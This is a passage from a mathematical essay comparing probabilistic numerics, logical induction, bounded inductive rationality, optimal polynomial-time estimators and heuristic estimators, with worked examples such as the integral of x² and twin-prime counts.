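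Sullivan calls a solver Bayesian only if it outputs exactly the distribution that these steps produce, which not every solver does. Hennig and colleagues add a rule for choosing the next evaluation. The choice can be independent of the values found so far, as with a regular grid, or it can depend on them.

Henri Poincaré had most of this idea in 1896, when he wrote an unknown function as a power series, A₀ + A₁x + A₂x² and so on, and gave the coefficients independent normal distributions. The statistician Persi Diaconis revived the idea in 1988. As *Unreasonable effectiveness of Monte Carlo* (2019) recounts, Diaconis wrote down an explicit formula for a function and asked what it means to "know" a function, since someone can have the formula and still not know the area under the curve. By 2015 Hennig and colleagues had shown that standard methods for integrals, linear equations, optimization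 and differential equations all return the most probable answer under some Gaussian prior.

The field now has its own software and its own conference. *ProbNum* (Wenger, Krämer and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library for probabilistic numerics. The *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Probabilistic Numerics* (PMLR, 2025) include a paper that treats solving Einstein's equations as Bayesian inference. The second conference was in Lappeenranta, Finland, in September 2026, and the *Proceedings of the 2nd International Conference on Probabilistic Numerics* (PMLR, 2026) cover topics from wind turbulence to vibration problems.

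### The integral in full

The simplest useful prior for the integral is Brownian motion, a random path that starts at 0, as x² does. Its change over any stretch of length h has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s²h, where s is the scale of the prior, and changes over separate stretches are independent. With s = 1, a typical path moves by about 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, and by about 0.3 over a tenth of that distance. Brownian motion is a Gaussian process, meaning that its values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Before any evaluation, the prior gives the integral a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of s/√3, or about 0.58s.

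Now suppose the reasoner divides the interval into n equal gaps of width h = 1/n and computes the function at the end of each gap. Any point inside a gap splits it into two stretches. The reasoner knows the path's total change across the gap from the values at its ends, and has to guess how much of that change happens in each stretch. The changes over the two stretches are independent, with variances proportional to the stretches' lengths, so the reasoner expects the total to divide in proportion to length. A third of the way across the gap, for example, the expected path has made a third of the change.

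The posterior mean is therefore a straight line between neighbouring points. The area under each line is h times the average of the two end values, and adding up these areas gives the trapezoid rule. For n = 10 the estimate is

0.1 × (0/2 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + … + 0.81 + 1/2) = 0.1 × 3.35 = 0.335.

The standard deviation takes a little more work. Let W(u) be the path's change from the left end of the gap to a distance u along it. The path departs from the straight line by D(u) = W(u) − (u/h)W(h), which is 0 at both ends. For u ≤ v, the covariance of D(u) and D(v) is s²u(h − v)/h. The variance of the area between the path and the line is the double integral of this covariance over the gap:

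(2s²/h) ∫₀ʰ (h − v) (∫₀ᵛ u du) dv = (s²/h) ∫₀ʰ (h − v)v² dv = (s²/h)(h⁴/3 − h⁴/4) = s²h³/12.

Departures in different gaps are independent, so their variances add. The total is n × s²(1/n)³/12 = s²/(12n²), and the standard deviation is its square root:

standard deviation = s / (n√12).

For n = 10 this is 0.029s. The solver's answer is then a normal distribution with mean 0.335 and standard deviation 0.029s.

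After evaluating the function at 0, 1/2 and 1, the reasoner with s = 1 should be 27% confident that the integral lies between 0.3 and 0.4.

| Gaps (n) | Estimate | Standard deviation, s = 1 | Credence that the integral is between 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 12% |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.144 | 27% |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.072 | 51% |
| 10 | 0.335 | 0.029 | 88% |

The estimates would be the same for any s, but the last two columns would change. Hennig and colleagues find this pattern throughout numerical mathematics, in which one classic method corresponds to a family of priors that give the same estimate with different uncertainties. Someone therefore has to choose a prior, and one option is to use the s that makes the observed changes most likely. For x² with ten gaps, that gives s ≈ 0.36 and a standard deviation of about 0.011, which is still well above the actual error of 0.0017.

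### Linear systems and differential equations

Solving a linear system means finding numbers that satisfy several equations at once. The prior is a normal distribution over the unknowns, and each evaluation computes one weighted combination of the equations. Suppose p + q = 3 and p − q = 1, and the prior makes p and q independent with mean 0 and variance 1. After the reasoner uses only the first equation, both unknowns have a posterior mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.5. She knows the sum exactly but has learned nothing about the difference. The second equation moves the means to 2 and 1 and removes all remaining doubt. Two equations hardly need this method, but large simulations can involve millions, and then the choice of which combinations to try first matters a lot.

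The best-known solver, BayesCG, takes its combinations from conjugate gradients, a fast classic method that chooses each one based on how far its current guess is from satisfying the equations. With a suitable prior, BayesCG's posterior mean is exactly the conjugate-gradient estimate. Hegde, Pförtner and Cockayne (2026) explain in *Affine Tracing* why the name is a misnomer. The combinations depend on the unknown solution, but the formula for the posterior treats them as fixed in advance, so the stated uncertainty is wrong.

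Hegde and colleagues start from a classic method in which every step multiplies the current guess by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. If the starting guess has a normal distribution, so does the guess after any number of steps, and that distribution is the solver's output. They prove that solvers which condition on combinations fixed in advance are a special case of this construction. Their software also builds the probabilistic version of a classic method from its ordinary code, which previously took pages of algebra for each new method.

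A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, and solving it means finding its value at later times. The prior is now over the whole path, and an evaluation imposes the equation at one moment. Take a quantity that is 1 at time 0 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size. At time 1 it is e, or about 2.718. Suppose the prior models the slope of the path as a Brownian motion with scale s. Given a starting value of 1 and a starting slope of 1, the solver predicts a value of 2 and a slope of 1 at time 1. But the equation requires the slope to equal the value. Conditioning on that requirement raises both to 2.5, with a standard deviation of s/2 for the value. This single step covers about 70% of the distance from the straight-line prediction to the correct value, and shorter steps are more accurate.

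*Stable and Scalable Probabilistic Numerical Solvers for Stiff and High-Dimensional ODEs* (Bosch, 2026) describes how solvers do this for nonlinear equations. At each step they predict, replace the equation with a linear approximation near the prediction, and update. This is the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects. Until recently such solvers struggled with systems that are both large and stiff, roughly meaning that some parts change so fast that a simple method has to take tiny steps throughout. The stable solvers needed time proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns, and the fast ones broke down. Bosch's solver avoids writing out the largest matrices. On a stiff problem with 4,096 unknowns, it took 27 minutes at its most demanding accuracy setting, while an older stable solver took about 105 minutes at its least demanding one. The experiments measure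 the error of the estimates but not the quality of the stated uncertainty.

### Gaussian processes on a limited budget

So far the only source of uncertainty has been unfinished computation. A scientist who fits a curve to measurements is also uncertain because there is too little data, and computation-aware Gaussian processes combine both kinds of uncertainty.

Gaussian-process regression puts a prior over curves and conditions it on n noisy measurements. Doing this exactly means solving n linear equations, which takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 10^15 for 100,000 measurements. Practitioners use approximations instead and then treat the approximate posterior as if it were the real one. Wenger, Pleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes*, object that this ignores a source of error which is just as real as the shortage of data.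 They place a probabilistic linear solver inside the regression and carry its remaining doubt through to the prediction. The variance of the prediction is then a sum:

combined uncertainty = mathematical uncertainty (too little data) + computational uncertainty (too little work).

Either term alone would be too expensive to compute, but the expensive parts cancel when they are added.

For example, suppose someone wants to know the temperature of a room. Her prior has variance 1, and she has readings from two thermometers, each with noise of variance 1. If she uses both readings, the posterior variance is 1/3. If she can do only one step of computation and uses it on the first reading, her variance is 1/2, of which 1/3 is mathematical and 1/6 is computational. If she uses the step on the sum of the two readings instead, the variance falls to 1/3 and the computational part is zero.

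In general, the posterior after i steps is what a reasoner with unlimited computing power would believe if she had seen only i weighted sums of the data. Seeing less data can't make her more certain, so with a fixed prior, the method is never more confident than the exact calculation.

Wenger and colleagues compared the method with a popular approximation that leaves out computational uncertainty, using benchmark datasets with about 5,000 to 57,000 training points. With more than a small number of reference points, their method predicted better on every dataset, even though they had tuned the prior's settings for the approximation. However, the two methods were not matched for computing time. Each step of their method takes time proportional to n², where n is the number of training points, while the approximation's time grows only in proportion to n.

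Later work has mostly tried to reduce this computing time. In *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024) limited each weighted sum to a few of the measurements and had the algorithm learn which sums retain the most information. The time then grows in proportion to n, and they trained a model on 1.8 million data points in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The choice of solver also matters. Hegde and colleagues fitted a map of the world's surface temperature on 1 January 2026 from 36,450 grid points, using a solver that first computes a rough answer on a coarser grid. The error fell much faster than with two earlier solvers, one of them BayesCG.

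Another follow-up, *Computation-Aware Learning for Stable Control with Gaussian Process* (2024), uses the combined uncertainty to design stable controllers for robots with little computing power, but notes that tracking computational uncertainty itself uses computation. A further follow-up, *Computation-Aware Robust Gaussian Processes*, shows that a single corrupted measurement can distort the posterior without limit, and proposes a more robust version of the method.

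### What a reasoner gains

The most obvious attraction is that the reasoner can stop at any time. Each row of the table above gives a credence that follows from the prior by exact conditioning. Even if the prior is bad, a solver's first credence follows correctly from it, whereas a logical inductor's early prices carry no such guarantee.

The user can also inspect that prior. Classical analysis gives error bounds for the trapezoid rule too, but they contain a constant that depends on the function and that the user usually doesn't know. The probabilistic derivation shows that the rule suits Brownian paths, which are so jagged that they have no slope anywhere, even though people also use it on smooth curves such as x².

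A reasoner who knows that her function is smooth can put that into her prior, for example by treating the slope as a Brownian motion that starts at 0. Sullivan notes that this kind of prior corresponds to joining the points with smooth cubic curves instead of straight lines. From the same three values, 0, 1/4 and 1, her estimate of the integral becomes 19/56, or about 0.339, compared with 0.375 from the trapezoid rule. The error is one seventh as large, with no extra evaluations.

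The improvement depends on the assumption being true. When Hennig and colleagues applied a very smooth prior to a jagged function, the result was both inaccurate and strongly overconfident. They also point out that priors are easier to check in numerical work than in most of statistics. A scientist often cannot check her prior against nature, but a program has the source code of the function it is integrating, and other programs can examine that code to find out, for instance, how many times the function is differentiable.

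Another argument is that a method that returns a distribution can pass its uncertainty on through a long calculation, in which one algorithm's output is the next one's input. Most numerical software already estimates its own error, but mainly to decide when to stop, and does not pass the estimate on with the answer. According to its abstract in ProbNum's *Accepted Papers*, *Propagating Model Uncertainty through Filtering-based Probabilistic Numerical ODE Solvers*, by Dingling Yao, Filip Tronarp and Nathanael Bosch, found that including the solver's own uncertainty helped to prevent overconfident forecasts, especially when the solver took large steps. A related benefit, listed in *Probabilistic Integration* (2015), is that the user can trace which part of a calculation contributes most of the error and spend more computing time there.

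This also helps users avoid needless computation. The abstract of the ICML tutorial *Probabilistic Numerics* argues that once the uncertainties of data and computation are expressed in the same terms, users can control one in relation to the other. For example, there is little point in computing an answer to ten digits if the measurements behind it are good to only two.

Information from one problem can also help a solver with the next. Hennig and colleagues demonstrated this by removing atmospheric blur from astronomical images, which required solving 40 related linear systems in sequence. When each solver started from the previous one's posterior mean, the later solvers began with about a tenth of the usual error and needed fewer steps.

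### Choosing the next evaluation

A solver can also decide what to compute next. By the derivation above, the variance of the integral is s²/12 times the sum of the cubes of the gap widths, so the best points are those that minimize this sum. Suppose the reasoner knows the integrand's values at 0 and 1 and can evaluate it at one more point. Evaluating at 1/2 leaves a standard deviation of 0.144s, and evaluating at 0.2 leaves 0.208s. The midpoint is best, and if the two ends are among the points, equal gaps are best for any n. Hennig (2018) describes the regular grid as the choice with the most expected information.

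The formula contains the positions of the points but none of the values found there. The same is true of any plain Gaussian process with a fixed prior and noise-free values, so the reasoner could have worked out every standard deviation in the table before evaluating anything. Even if she fits s to the values as she goes, the new s multiplies every option's standard deviation by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

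*BayesSum* (Kang, Briol and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from integrals to sums over discrete sets. The estimate is a weighted sum of function values, and computing the weights takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points. But the weights don't depend on the function, so a user can compute them once and reuse them for other functions evaluated at the same points. Each new estimate then takes time proportional only to the number of points.

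It is also a serious limitation. If the function turned out to be flat on the left and erratic on the right, a sensible person would sample the right more closely, but a solver using a plain Gaussian process with a fixed prior never would. A solver needs a different kind of model to respond to unexpected values. Many integrals in statistics involve functions that can't be negative, and one way to include that constraint is to model the function's square root and then square it. Uncertainty about the function is then largest where its values are large, so the solver evaluates it more often there.

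Hennig and colleagues tested a solver called WSABI on an integral over 19 variables from the search for planets around other stars. WSABI assumes the function being integrated is positive and chooses its points as it goes. It reached a given accuracy in far less actual running time than methods based on random sampling. A simpler probabilistic solver that used randomly sampled points did only about as well as random sampling, so WSABI's gain seems to have come largely from choosing the points rather than from putting a distribution on the answer.

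### Whether a fixed number can have a probability

All of this may seem misguided to someone who thinks of probability as a matter of chance. The integral of x² from 0 to 1 was 1/3 before anybody computed it, so on that view it is unclear what it could mean to say that the integral has a 27% probability of lying between 0.3 and 0.4.

The field gives the same reply as it does for the digits of pi, that the probability measures missing information. Hennig and colleagues add a historical parallel. In 1805 Adrien-Marie Legendre published the method of least squares as a rule for fitting a curve to data, with no mention of probability. Four years later Carl Friedrich Gauss derived the same rule from a probabilistic model of the errors, which also let the user say how uncertain the fitted curve was. Similarly, the Brownian-motion prior gives the same estimate as the trapezoid rule and adds a measure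 of its uncertainty, so someone who rejects the prior can still use the estimate of 0.335.

The objection would also rule out most Monte Carlo error bars, which many people accept and the objection's proponents probably don't want to give up. Monte Carlo methods estimate an integral by evaluating the function at random points. But a computer's "random" numbers usually come from a deterministic program, so the estimate is as fixed in advance as the integral. Hennig and colleagues describe the user's doubt about the program's output as another case of missing information.

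The field's reply answers the charge that such probabilities are meaningless, but it does not settle whose missing information they measure. The 27% is the credence of a reasoner who knows three values and takes the function to be a Brownian path with s = 1. Anyone who has read the formula x² should reject that assumption, because the curve is smooth. The solver's credence is therefore that of someone who knows less than the person running it. The defence has to be that a few extra evaluations may take less work than analysing the formula. That defence is weak for x² but much stronger for exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), whose integral has no simple formula.

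## Three other accounts of bounded estimates

Logical inductors and solvers both produce probabilities before anyone decides how to use them. Other researchers have proposed judging a bounded estimate by the rewards an agent earns from relying on it, by its average error over a stated range of problems, or by the arguments that support it.

### An agent that has to keep its promises

Suppose an agent can choose between 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is a 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should compute the digit first, which nobody can do. If such digits are unpredictable in practice, the agent should clearly take the 60 cents. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) try to explain why in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*.

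Their agent faces an endless series of choices like this one. In each round it picks an option, estimates the reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. It never finds out what the other options would have paid. Its rivals are hypotheses, which are efficient programs that also recommend an option in each round and promise a reward for it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

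- in the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards;
- if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Each condition is trivial to meet alone, but an agent has to choose well to meet both. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and if an agent always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more than its estimate.

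Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a ticket on the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a sure payment of x cents, where x varies from round to round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly x. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely often. Another hypothesis always recommends the ticket and promises 49 cents. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the ticket pays 50 cents on average in the tests, so the agent cannot keep estimating less than 49 cents either. The same is true of any other promise below 50 cents. The agent's estimate must therefore approach or exceed the larger of 50 cents and x, and in the long run its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate. To earn that much, the agent must take the ticket when x is below 50 and the payment when x is above 50, in all but a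 vanishing fraction of rounds. It ends up acting as if the digit had a probability of 1/2, although it never states a probability for any sentence.

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that runs an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less. The winner's recommendation becomes the agent's choice, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so it can bid again after early losses.

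This takes only slightly more time than running the hypotheses, whereas the logical induction algorithm has to search through lists of prices. Some extra time is unavoidable, because if the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's next choice, recommend something else and promise $1, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

The theory also covers choices whose payoffs depend on the agent itself. In one example, an agent can take 50 cents for certain or a box that contains $1 if the agent's program takes the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew all the logical facts would know its own choice. If it knew it was going to take the 50 cents, it would know that the box held $1 and take the box instead, which is a contradiction. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the 50 cents, because a hypothesis that predicts 50 cents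 for doing so is always right. Oesterheld and colleagues report that feeding a logical inductor's probabilities into ordinary expected-utility calculations does not produce the same behaviour, because such calculations need the value of options that the agent will not take.

The guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent can satisfy them and still take the worse option for a very long time. In the paper's example of an allowance, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. The agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance, which is about $12 after 1,000 rounds, so by then its average estimate is at most about 1.2 cents above its average reward. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends an option that always pays 49 cents and promises exactly that, while hypothesis 10 has found an option that always pays 60 cents, and no other hypothesis bids. Hypothesis 10 needs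 about 10^21 rounds to save up 49 cents and win an auction, and until then the agent takes the worse option. If we replace n by √n in the formula, which the theory also allows, the wait falls to about 640 rounds, but the limit on average overestimation after 1,000 rounds rises to about 10 cents.

Oesterheld and colleagues argue that a better theory couldn't fill this gap, because no theory can determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to offer on an open conjecture. Their results on games also allow many outcomes. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round, but they can also settle near any other outcome that gives both players more than they could secure alone.

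The test against efficient rivals with limited budgets comes from logical induction, which partly inspired the theory. Like a solver, though, the agent estimates only the quantity at hand and learns only from the options it chose to examine. In exchange for this narrower task, it gives up coherence among its estimates. The paper leaves open whether a stronger version of the criterion would make those estimates fit together, as an inductor's prices eventually do.

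### The smallest error an efficient program can reach

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines that a car with the number plate 7614829 drives past and a friend offers 10 to 1 that the number is not prime. Nobody can factor it on the spot. But the 1 in ln N rule for primes gives a probability of about 6%. The number is odd, which doubles the probability, and neither 3 nor 5 divides it, which multiplies the probability by 3/2 and by 5/4. The result is a little over 22%. The bet breaks even at 9%, so it is worth taking. (It loses, as 7614829 is 271 × 28,099.)

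For this one number, an estimate of 0 would have been better than 22%. To explain what is good about 22%, Kosoy considers a rule for making estimates, applies it to a whole distribution of problems, and measures its average squared error. Suppose some of the problems look alike to the rule, so that it gives them all the same estimate q, and the answer is yes for a fraction p of them. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the average squared error on these problems is

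p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

This is smallest when q = p, so the rule does best by reporting the true frequency among the problems it cannot tell apart.

The definition needs a distribution of problems for every problem size k. An estimator P is optimal if it runs in time polynomial in k and, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P − answer)² ≤ average of (Q − answer)² + ε(k),

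where in the simplest version ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in k.

The number plate does not illustrate this very well. Mathematicians have had a polynomial-time test for primes since 2002, so an optimal estimator would give the right answer almost every time. The 22% is the estimate of someone limited to mental arithmetic. Cryptography provides a better example. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe, without proof, that such functions exist. If they do, no efficient program given only a function's output can answer certain yes-or-no questions about its input noticeably better than a coin toss, so a constant estimate of 1/2 is optimal for those questions.

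Much of ordinary probability theory, including calibration, follows from the definition. Suppose an estimator assigns 0.25 to a tenth of the problems, but the answer is yes for half of them. Changing the estimate to 0.5 on that tenth, and leaving the others alone, would lower the average squared error by 0.1 × 0.25², or about 0.006. An improvement of that size at every k would mean that the original estimator was not optimal. The right correction may differ with problem size, so the theorem has to allow programs a short hint, called advice, for each size. Kosoy also proves that optimal estimates for two mutually exclusive claims add up to an optimal estimate for "one or the other", and that any two optimal estimators for the same problem differ very little on average.

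With enough advice, every problem has an optimal estimator, because the advice can name the best short program. Finding that program may be impossible. Kosoy's more useful theorem covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate practice questions with answers. For integrals, it can choose a function F, differentiate it to get f, and record F(1) − F(0) as the integral of f from 0 to 1. The estimator generates many such pairs and runs every program up to a certain length on all of them for a fixed time. It keeps the program with the smallest total squared error and applies it to the new question. Even with a limit of 10 bits, which is far too short for a program to do much, the estimator would run about 2,000 programs on 10,000 practice questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over the chosen collection of integrals, not for a particular one such as the integral of x².

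The definition handles the standard example of logical uncertainty badly. Let problem size k contain a single question, whether digit number 2^k of pi is a 7. Suppose one rival estimator always outputs 0 and another always outputs 1. For every k, one of them is exactly right, and an optimal estimator has to do about as well as both. An estimate of 10% is therefore never optimal, however unpredictable the digits are. Unless some efficient program can compute the digits, no optimal estimator exists without advice, and advice helps only by containing the answer. A logical inductor avoids this problem because a trader has to make money over many days, and a trader that always bets on 7 loses in the long run. In Kosoy's setting, an estimate of 10% can be optimal if the digit's position is drawn at random from a large range for each k, but someone then has to choose the range.

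So the theory requires a choice much like a solver's choice of prior. Expected squared error is also a standard for estimates in both cases, since the mean of a solver's posterior has the smallest expected squared error, under its prior, of any estimate based on the same evaluations. Kosoy's theory and logical induction both involve a comparison with all efficient rivals, and both guarantee little about any particular k.

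### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

Number theorists are confident of many statements that nobody has proved, and they can usually explain why. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, want a theory in which such explanations determine the estimate. They are looking for a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and always returns a best guess. The estimator has to combine the arguments but does not have to find them. A proof checker, by contrast, takes a statement and a supposed proof, and its output is informative about the statement only if the proof is valid.

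Many of these arguments rely on the same default. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we presume that they are independent and multiply:

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

One can estimate the number of twin prime pairs, x and x + 2, below a million by assuming that the two numbers are prime independently of each other. A number in this range is prime with a probability of about 1/ln(1,000,000), or 1 in 13.8. Both numbers are then prime with a probability of about 1 in 190.9, which gives an estimate of 5,239 pairs.

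New arguments then point out ways in which the two events are related. If x is odd, so is x + 2. Both are therefore odd half the time, whereas independence would make it a quarter of the time, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 works in the other direction. Of the three possible remainders of x, only one leaves both x and x + 2 free of the factor 3. That is a probability of 1/3, compared with 4/9 under independence, and the estimate falls by a quarter. For any odd prime p, the correction is

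(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)².

| Argument taken into account | Correction | Estimated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5,239 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | × 2 | 10,478 |
| Divisibility by 3 | × 3/4 | 7,859 |
| Divisibility by 5 | × 15/16 | 7,368 |
| Divisibility by 7 | × 35/36 | 7,163 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | × 0.966 | 6,917 |
| Primes are denser among smaller numbers | × 1.19 | 8,248 |

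The true count is 8,169, so the last estimate is off by 1%. Together the divisibility arguments raise the original estimate by about 30%. Christiano and colleagues stop there, because the correction in the last row shrinks as the range grows.

The estimates don't improve steadily. After the argument about 3, the error is 310 pairs. After the arguments about 5, 7 and the larger primes, which are all valid, it rises to 1,252. Christiano and colleagues accept that even an ideal estimator would behave like this, and that someone who picked true arguments to mislead it would usually succeed.

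They also separate two kinds of doubt about such an estimate. The estimator's probabilities cover the chance that a range with one expected pair contains none or three, but not the possibility that somebody will notice a new relationship. For example, the reasoning above gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many twin primes, but it also gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until someone points out that one of the two is always even.

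Fermat's last theorem is a less obvious case. A similar calculation suggests that a³ + b³ = c³ almost certainly has a solution in positive whole numbers, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, an outcome with a 5% chance under the same calculation. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Taking this argument into account changes the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

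The weakest part of the proposal is that its probabilities leave out this kind of doubt. A heuristic estimator that has accepted the argument above already gives the conjecture a probability of 1, so Zhang's bound on prime gaps could not raise it, although the bound tempted Garrabrant and colleagues to be more confident. In 2026 Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI, lowered the bound to 186 with the help of AI, from a 2014 record of 246, and this would not change the estimate either. Su told Han (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that a proof of the conjecture itself was still far away.

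### Looking for the estimator

Christiano and colleagues list six conditions that an estimator should meet, though they knew of no estimator that meets them all. It should return the right value for a constant, and its estimate for a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also presume that two quantities are independent when no argument links them.

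Even very small problems are difficult. One of their examples is a logic circuit with three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we treat its gates as independent, we estimate a 47% probability that it outputs 1. The correct figure is 25%, because two of the gates share an input and so aren't independent. Their best attempt at a general method tracks selected correlations between gates, but often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

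A solver already does part of this for a very restricted kind of argument. For example, "the square of 1/2 is 1/4" is an argument about the integral of x², and a Gaussian-process solver revises its estimate of the integral when given that value. Its estimates add up correctly, and they don't depend on the order in which it receives the function values. But a plain solver cannot use a proof that the function never decreases.

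The disagreement with logical induction is more direct. A logical inductor would not automatically raise its price for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument above. It would learn to trust arguments of that type only after seeing many of them predict well. Christiano and colleagues want to know what the inductor would have learned by then, which seems a fair question for a theory of mathematical reasoning. But the inductor's trust is at least based on the arguments' record, whereas the only standard so far for telling good arguments from spurious ones for a heuristic estimator is mathematicians' intuition.

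*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) tries to make the standard more precise by requiring that an estimator not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the integers from 101 to 120. With no calculation, each digit has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, a proof that the second is 4 returns it to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value of 78. Before any proof is seen, the expected value of the later estimate should be 90, because if it were 85, the current estimate should already be 85.

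In symbols, write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The condition is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

A solver that exactly conditions its prior satisfies the corresponding law for expected values, and a logical inductor satisfies a version of it in the long run. For a heuristic estimator, the law is too easy to satisfy without any reasoning. The estimator could recognise any question about its own later estimate and answer with its current one.

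So Christiano and colleagues also studied a condition that does not mention the estimator's opinion of itself. Over a given distribution of problems, the error should average zero, and it should still average zero after we multiply it by some simple predictor X:

average of (Y − estimate of Y) × X = 0.

Kosoy's theory contains nearly the same condition, with every efficient program in place of X. The search for a standard based on arguments thus returned to one that depends on a stated distribution of problems. Satisfying the condition can also be computationally hard. For the expected product of several correlated normal variables, finding an estimator that satisfies it and is linear in the predictors is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that nonlinear estimators are no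 easier to compute.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the AI safety group behind this work, has since adopted a more concrete goal. In 2025 it turned to outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the group hopes eventually to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. Sampling works poorly for very rare events. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had pointed out that telling a probability of 2^-256 from one of 2^-512 would take about 2^256 random samples, while an argument about a circuit's structure can sometimes do it quickly.

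Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* sets out the matching sampling principle, the conjecture behind the new goal. The conjecture is that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works from the structure of the problem should be able to estimate it at least as well. The group is testing this on simple networks with random weights. By 2026 it had fairly general methods that compete with sampling on one family of problems, and the Alignment Research Center had opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. Hennig and colleagues had already judged the WSABI solver by comparing it with random sampling. An experiment can settle that comparison without anyone deciding which arguments are good.

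## What each model guarantees after a finite amount of computation

A reasoner who must act after a finite amount of computation needs guarantees that hold at that point. Almost all the theorems about logical inductors describe the long run. A probabilistic numerical solver has an error bound that holds after any number of evaluations, but the bound depends on a number that the evaluations cannot determine.

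### When good behaviour starts

Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors learn patterns "in a timely manner". For provability induction, this means that for every margin ε there is a day N such that, on every later day n, the price of the theorem Aₙ is above 1 − ε. The definition puts no limit on N, so if ε is 0.05, the inductor would count as timely whether N was 1,000 or 10^1000.

A market can have badly wrong prices on one day and still be a logical inductor. For example, if we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to zero, including those of "1+1=2" and its negation, the altered market still qualifies. If some efficient trader exploited it, we could rewrite the trader's program to make no trades on day 23 and to use zero whenever it would look up a price from that day. On every other day it would place the same orders at the same prices. Its net worth would differ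 only by the value of one day's trades, which is bounded. The rewritten trader would therefore exploit the original market, which no efficient trader can do.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A program could therefore set every price to zero for the first billion days, then switch to the standard algorithm's prices, and still have every long-run property of a logical inductor. An inductor can also be completely certain of a falsehood for a while; the paper's example is that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. The inductor always corrects such errors eventually, but there is no guarantee of when.

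A specific inductor may do better than the criterion requires. In the standard algorithm, the trading firm is never more than $1 ahead or $2 behind. The copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2^(k+b) in the firm, so it can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead. Suppose the fifth trader on the list is the one from the proof of provability induction, which buys one unproved theorem at a time for less than 95 cents. With a budget of $1, it can never be more than $192 ahead. It gains at least 5 cents a round, so it can complete at most 3,840 rounds.

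This limits the number of rounds but not the number of days, because each round lasts until a proof arrives. Suppose again that the first theorem takes one day to prove and each later one takes ten times longer. If the trader buys the second theorem on day 2, the proof arrives on day 10. If it buys the eleventh theorem on day 11, the proof arrives on day ten billion, and the next round ends on a day whose number has about ten billion digits. Fifth place is also very early in a list of all programs. For the millionth trader, the limit in dollars has about 300,000 digits.

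### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of $1 if the axioms prove the sentence. This holds for any logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic.

Suppose that a program f did compute them, so that for every provable sentence A, the price of A is above 1 − ε on every day after f(A, ε). Given any sentence A, run two searches side by side:

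- go through all possible proofs, looking for a proof of A;
- go through all days n and whole numbers b, looking for a missed deadline, which is a day n > f(A, 1/b) on which the price of A is 1 − 1/b or less.

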